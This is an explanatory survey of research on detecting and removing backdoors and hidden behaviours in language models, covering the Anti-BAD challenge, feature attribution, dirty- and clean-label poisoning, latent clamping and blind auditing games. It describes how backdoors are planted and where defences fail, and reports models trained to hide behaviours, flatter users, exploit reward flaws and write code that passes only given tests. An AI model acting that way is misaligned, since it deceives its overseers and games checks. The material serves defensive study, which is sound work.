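The Anti-BAD Challenge at SaTML 2026 tested only the removal of backdoors. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* sets out conditions close to those of an ordinary user, who has no training data, no information about the backdoor and no clean model. Entrants received backdoored language models for text generation, classification and multilingual tasks. They could practise on development models with examples of triggered inputs, but the final test used new models.

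The final score was the geometric mean of usefulness and protection:

score = √(usefulness × protection)

Usefulness measures performance on clean inputs, and protection measures how well the entry suppressed the backdoor on triggered inputs. An entry scores zero if its model can't do its task or if the trigger always activates the backdoor, regardless of its result on the other measure.

The table shows the final results of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), averaged over the two tasks of each type. The clean reference is a model trained without a backdoor. The simple baseline takes a weighted average of the backdoored models' weights.

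| | Generation | Classification | Multilingual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 91.6 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Clean reference | 88.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Averaged weights | 92.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 81.2 |

Averaging the weights of several models beat the clean reference on text generation without any search for a trigger, a target or a responsible feature. It probably works by diluting triggers. If only one of three models has learned a particular trigger, an equal average keeps a third of the change that created it, while abilities that all three share survive. Averaging did much worse on the other tasks, and an auditor with only one suspect model couldn't use it.

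A repaired model can beat the clean reference without being safer than a model nobody attacked. The clean model loses points for ordinary mistakes, so an entry can overtake it by doing the task better. Entrants also submitted outputs rather than repaired models, so the score reflects how they handled the test inputs.

The test covered only the triggers the organisers had planted, so it would have missed any surviving alternative triggers like those in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

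## Tracing one behaviour in a language model

A picture classifier has a logit for "hummingbird", but a chatbot has no logit for "dangerous advice". It writes one token at a time, and at each step it has a separate logit for every token in its vocabulary. To audit a behaviour, the auditor needs one number for a whole reply. The usual choice is the logarithm of the reply's probability:

log P(reply) = sum over the reply's tokens of log P(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

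On its own, this number is a poor target. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers for a headache, features for English, medicine and polite answers all made that reply more likely, but they would have done the same for safe advice. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use a harmless reply to the same prompt in place of the rival class:

margin = log P(reply with the behaviour) − log P(reply without it)

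They score latents only at the prompt's tokens. Both replies follow the same prompt, so a latent's activity is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The first-order estimate of its contribution to the margin is therefore

(slope for the reply with the behaviour − slope for the reply without it) × (activity − average activity)

Each slope is the rate at which that reply's log-probability rises as the latent becomes more active. In a made-up example, a medicine latent is 3.0 above its average and has a slope of 0.4 for both replies, so it adds 1.2 to each log-probability and nothing to the margin. A recklessness latent is 0.5 above its average, with slopes of 0.6 for the dangerous reply and −0.4 for the safe one. It adds 0.5 to the margin, so it ranks above the medicine latent.

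Because the score covers only the prompt, it can miss a latent that becomes active partway through the reply. The method also needs prompts on which the model sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't. If a behaviour appears only with a trigger the auditor doesn't have, the auditor can't sample a bad reply to score.

### Two misbehaving models

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing reported testing the method on two models. One had learned from fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information and started to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, a pattern called emergent misalignment. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 35 pairs of replies from the health model and 148 from the other. For each model, they averaged the scores over prompt tokens and pairs, then kept the 100 latents with the highest averages.

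They tested each of these latents by steering. They subtracted it from the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. A language model graded the new replies. Many of the latents changed the behaviour more than random latents typically did. In the health model, several of the top latents had directions close to those of output tokens such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

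An earlier OpenAI method ranked latents by how much their activation differed between the misbehaving model and the well-behaved one. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This agrees with the ResNet-50 results, where contributions identified the channels a class depended on better than activations did. Ranking by attribution also requires only the misbehaving model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things unrelated to the behaviour.

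The researchers started with behaviours they had already seen, so this was debugging, not a search for an unknown fault.

### One latent at the top of both lists

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent on either list. It activates most strongly on long political arguments and emotional public commentary. Steering with it made the model write aggressive and incendiary text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

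They present it as a surprising fact about the model that a single feature for over-the-top content can push it towards two seemingly unrelated faults. The evidence for a shared cause is fairly good, since the two rankings started from different behaviours and steering confirmed both. It's also plausible that a chatbot draws on a dramatic style both when it encourages a crime and when it enthusiastically endorses a user's grievance.

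But the result could also mean that the ranking isn't very specific. Both sets of pairs contrast a bad reply with a good one, so a latent for anything the bad replies share, such as a heated tone, would rank higher in both lists. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a grader may mark incendiary text as bad whatever the question. The comparison with random latents doesn't rule it out either, since few random latents would make a model's writing heated.

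An auditor could test this by adding the latent and measuring its effect on other outputs, as with the specificity ratio for the feeder. If the latent also made recipes and travel tips more dramatic, it would look more like a feature that controls style in general. Another test would use pairs in which the bad reply is calm and the good one is emphatic. If the latent still ranked first, tone couldn't explain its rank. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report neither test.

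The latent could cause both faults and still be a poor description of either. Suppressing it might make both behaviours rarer, but the model might still recommend a dangerous dose in a calm tone.

### A backdoor in four conditions

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used feature contributions to study why defences that stop one kind of backdoor often fail against another. They compared two kinds of attack:

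- In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of another class and gives them the target label. The stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs are an example.
- In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The cats in hats are an example.

On Llama-3.1-8B, two existing defences cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 16–17% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. Another defence cut clean-label attacks to 31% but left dirty-label attacks at 92%.

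Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and a safety task. The triggers were a rare token, an ordinary phrase and a style of writing. For each backdoor, they ran a clean model and the poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. In each of the four conditions, they measured the target label's logit minus the correct label's logit. They then split the total change in this margin, from the clean model on a clean input to the poisoned model on a triggered one:

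total change = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

The trigger effect is the change from adding the trigger to the clean model's input. The weight effect is the change from replacing the clean model with the poisoned one on a clean input. The interaction is the remaining change, which appears only when the poisoned model's input contains the trigger. The table shows dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B for the news task.

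| Trigger | Total change | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Writing style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

A large interaction is what makes something a backdoor, so these figures mainly confirm that the attacks worked as intended. The more informative step was to find the latents behind the change. The researchers computed each latent's contribution to the margin in every condition:

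contribution = activation × [latent's direction · (target label's output weights − correct label's output weights)]

They ranked latents by how much this contribution changed between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered ones, and usually kept 60. This is a class-conditional ranking by margin, with the right target class. It counts only a latent's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers.

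### Four roles for a feature

Zeng and colleagues sorted the selected latents into four roles by when they were active. The table gives one example of each, with its average activation.

| Role | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
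| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction latent responds only when the poisoned model receives the trigger. A suppressed latent is normally active but becomes inactive when the backdoor fires. The one in the table had supported the correct label, so deactivating it moved the margin towards the target. A mixed latent is active on ordinary inputs and may become more active when the backdoor fires. Poisoning raises the activation of a weight-modified latent whether or not the trigger is present.

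For the news task on Gemma, 27 to 35 of the top 60 latents were interaction latents in dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. Mixed latents were the largest group in clean-label attacks, with 23 to 26. Across all models and tasks, dirty-label attacks had 22 to 35 interaction latents and clean-label attacks had 1 to 19.

This fits how the two attacks train a model. In a dirty-label attack, the model has to override evidence for the correct label, so a separate mechanism for the trigger is useful. In a clean-label attack, the trigger always appears alongside real evidence for the target class, so the model can combine the two in the same features. So a defence that looks for a separate trigger mechanism would do well against dirty-label attacks and badly against clean-label ones.

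The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Sorting latents into roles requires a minimum activation, which the researchers set at 0.5. At that setting, interaction latents made up 49% of the selected latents for dirty-label attacks on Gemma and 18% for clean-label attacks. At 0.25 or 1.0, the figures were about 38% and 28%. For Llama, the researchers also tried requiring an interaction latent to be 2.5 times as active as in the other conditions, instead of twice as active. This stricter rule should have made the group smaller, but the dirty-label share rose from 49% to 92%.

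### Resetting suspicious latents

The researchers then tried to disable the backdoors by clamping latents to the values they had in a reference model. They used a different ranking for this, because a defender wouldn't know the trigger or the target. They compared the inputs they wanted to protect with a small set of clean inputs and scored each latent by

|average on the inputs to protect − average on clean inputs| / standard deviation on clean inputs

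(with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). They clamped the latents with the highest scores.

Before clamping, the attacks succeeded 61–100% of the time. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, clamping reduced this to at most 15.4% in all 54 combinations of model, task and attack, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. With only the original pretrained model as the reference, success rates were mostly below 10% on the news and film-review tasks but as high as 28% on the safety task.

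These are strong results, but they don't directly test the four roles or the contribution ranking, because the researchers chose which latents to clamp by activation. The scores also depend on enough of the inputs to be protected containing the trigger. For each method, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they reached with little loss of accuracy. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure that rate, so they couldn't use it to choose the same settings. A defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the task could use that model instead.

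### Latents shared across backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors rely on the same latents. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and ranked latents by the change in activation between the two models. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one that made it comply with harmful requests, one that made it write a fixed threatening message, and one that made it refuse to answer without a password. Five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

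The researchers then used these five latents to steer models with four other backdoors. The table shows the best result from any of the five. "Switching off" is the reduction in attack success on triggered prompts, and "switching on" is how often the behaviour appeared on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Switching off | Switching on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a certain country | 81% | 78% |
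| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights directly | 42% | 30% |

Results for individual latents are more mixed. The latent that completely switched off the refusal backdoor had no effect on triggered prompts for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. An auditor facing a new backdoor wouldn't know which of the five latents to use.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the latents act as a general switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained. The latents may also partly reflect the fine-tuning itself. The three source backdoors came from the same kind of fine-tuning on the same base model, and the comparison was with that base model before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a useful control because it might show some of the same changes. The weaker results for the backdoor planted by direct weight editing fit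 this explanation, but they could also mean that weight editing creates a different mechanism.

The researchers also trained a classifier on latents from the harmful-request backdoor and tested it on other backdoors without retraining. The average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones, not how well it separates backdoored models from clean models. The classifier could therefore flag triggered prompts only if the auditor's data already contained some.

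The shared latents were more useful for preventing backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned models on poisoned data while suppressing the directions of these latents. In Qwen3-8B, the country backdoor's success rate fell from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%, although the researchers had used neither backdoor to choose the latents. The method worked less well elsewhere; in Gemma-3-4B, for instance, the country backdoor's rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

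One kind of backdoor didn't use the five shared latents. The researchers trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared latents didn't respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably stop it. Two other latents, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, did control it.

### What is visible without the trigger

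Both studies used the trigger and a clean model to find the latents that explained a backdoor, so they don't show that an auditor would find an unknown backdoor. For example, the interaction latent in Zeng and colleagues' table would not have stood out on clean inputs, where its average activation was 0.4 in the poisoned model and 0.5 in the clean one.

Weight-modified latents are more promising because they change even on clean inputs. On the news task in Gemma, 8 to 18 of the top 60 latents were weight-modified for clean-label attacks, but only 1 to 9 were for dirty-label attacks. The auditor would still need a clean model for comparison and a way to separate these changes from those caused by harmless fine-tuning. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text using harmless prompts, needs neither but works best when that text is fixed.

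### Blind audits

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked human teams to examine a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. Three of the four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor.

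Researchers built 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An auditing agent knew that the model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

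With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools automatically generated many varied prompts and ran the model on all of them, which raised success to 52–58%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

They did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

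Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Even with a relevant feature on the list, the agent still had to work out what to test.

The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and ranked latents by activation. This wasn't a class-conditional audit because it didn't target a specific output to explain.

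### Did anyone rank features by contribution?

Three other studies gave AI agents sparse autoencoders under different conditions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted simple decision rules in small models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted demographic shortcuts in models that answer medical questions.

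| Study | What the agent knew | Latents ranked by | Benefit from the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The model has a planted behaviour | Activation | Little overall |
| Zhong and colleagues | Ten inputs and the model's decisions | Gradient-based relevance to the decision | None that was reliable |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A conversation and one possible cause | Activation | None |
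| Wang and colleagues | Ten answers given where the planted bias applied | Activation | Depended on the bias |

Only Zhong and colleagues ranked latents by their relevance to an output. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. An agent saw ten examples, tried to work out the rule, and then predicted the model's other decisions.

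Some of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When they were false or missing, gradient-based scores for the ten pieces of information improved the agent's accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. The largest gains came from RelP, which had also given better estimates than plain gradients in tests on GPT-2. The ranked latents, shown with written labels, did not reliably help.

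This is some evidence against contribution rankings, but the task favoured input scores. If the hidden rule depends on a car's year and colour, a score for each piece of information directly shows that those two details matter. A latent labelled "vehicle descriptions" may contribute to the decision without showing which detail mattered. The autoencoders also came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the original model, so they may have had no latent for a rule the researchers added later.

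Zhong and colleagues suggest a more general reason. The gradient scores varied mainly with which information affected the decision (contribution), while the other tools' outputs varied mainly with what information was present and what its values were (activation).

### Planted shortcuts in medical models

Wang and colleagues' models had shortcuts much like those in the ImageNet classifiers. One set of models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. Others recommended aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. For each of 163 models, an AI agent looked at ten answers, questioned the model further, and described any bias it found.

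The agent did best with race, then gender, then age. All three internal tools, including the autoencoder, helped with race. With age, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Even without internal tools, the agent did better with models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's group, so some of these shortcuts were visible in the text.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues took 80 of the *Pando* models and trained new versions with the same rules, using a method that preserved more of the original model's general abilities. The logit lens, which reads a layer's activations as if they were about to become output tokens, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool's poor results may therefore come partly from damage that the training did to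 the model.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues found their cases by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looking for unexpected replies. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with those names and in 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

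An AI agent then read the conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Neither access to a sparse autoencoder nor access to two tools that describe activations in words improved its predictions. The result was the same with three AI models as the agent. Another model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success.

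The tools usually showed both the possible cause and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One of the tools that write descriptions produced an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools work better on planted behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves unexpected traces of a concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An agent can find the concept by looking for whatever seems out of place. In the programming example, the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so the agent would have learned little from seeing latents for them.

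A contribution score might supply the missing link, but the researchers didn't test one. They excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's internal activity would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. A gradient-based contribution score would approximate the effect of such changes without making them.

In a blind audit testing a contribution score, the agent would first have to find a suspicious reply through ordinary questioning, then sample a harmless reply to the same prompt and rank the latents that separate the two. This could help the agent identify the cause of a behaviour, but it wouldn't help with a behaviour that never appeared during questioning.

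### Making the behaviour appear

Two recent methods try to bring out hidden behaviour by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing their triggers. The training examples didn't need to resemble the hidden behaviour closely. The method has not yet been compared with other auditing tools.

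Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. In their tests, it detected all seven planted behaviours and reported false ones about half as often as the closest earlier method. The auditor needs the model's fine-tuning data, which a company checking its own model would have but someone who downloaded the model usually wouldn't. Neither method ranks internal features, but either could produce the suspicious replies that a contribution ranking starts from.
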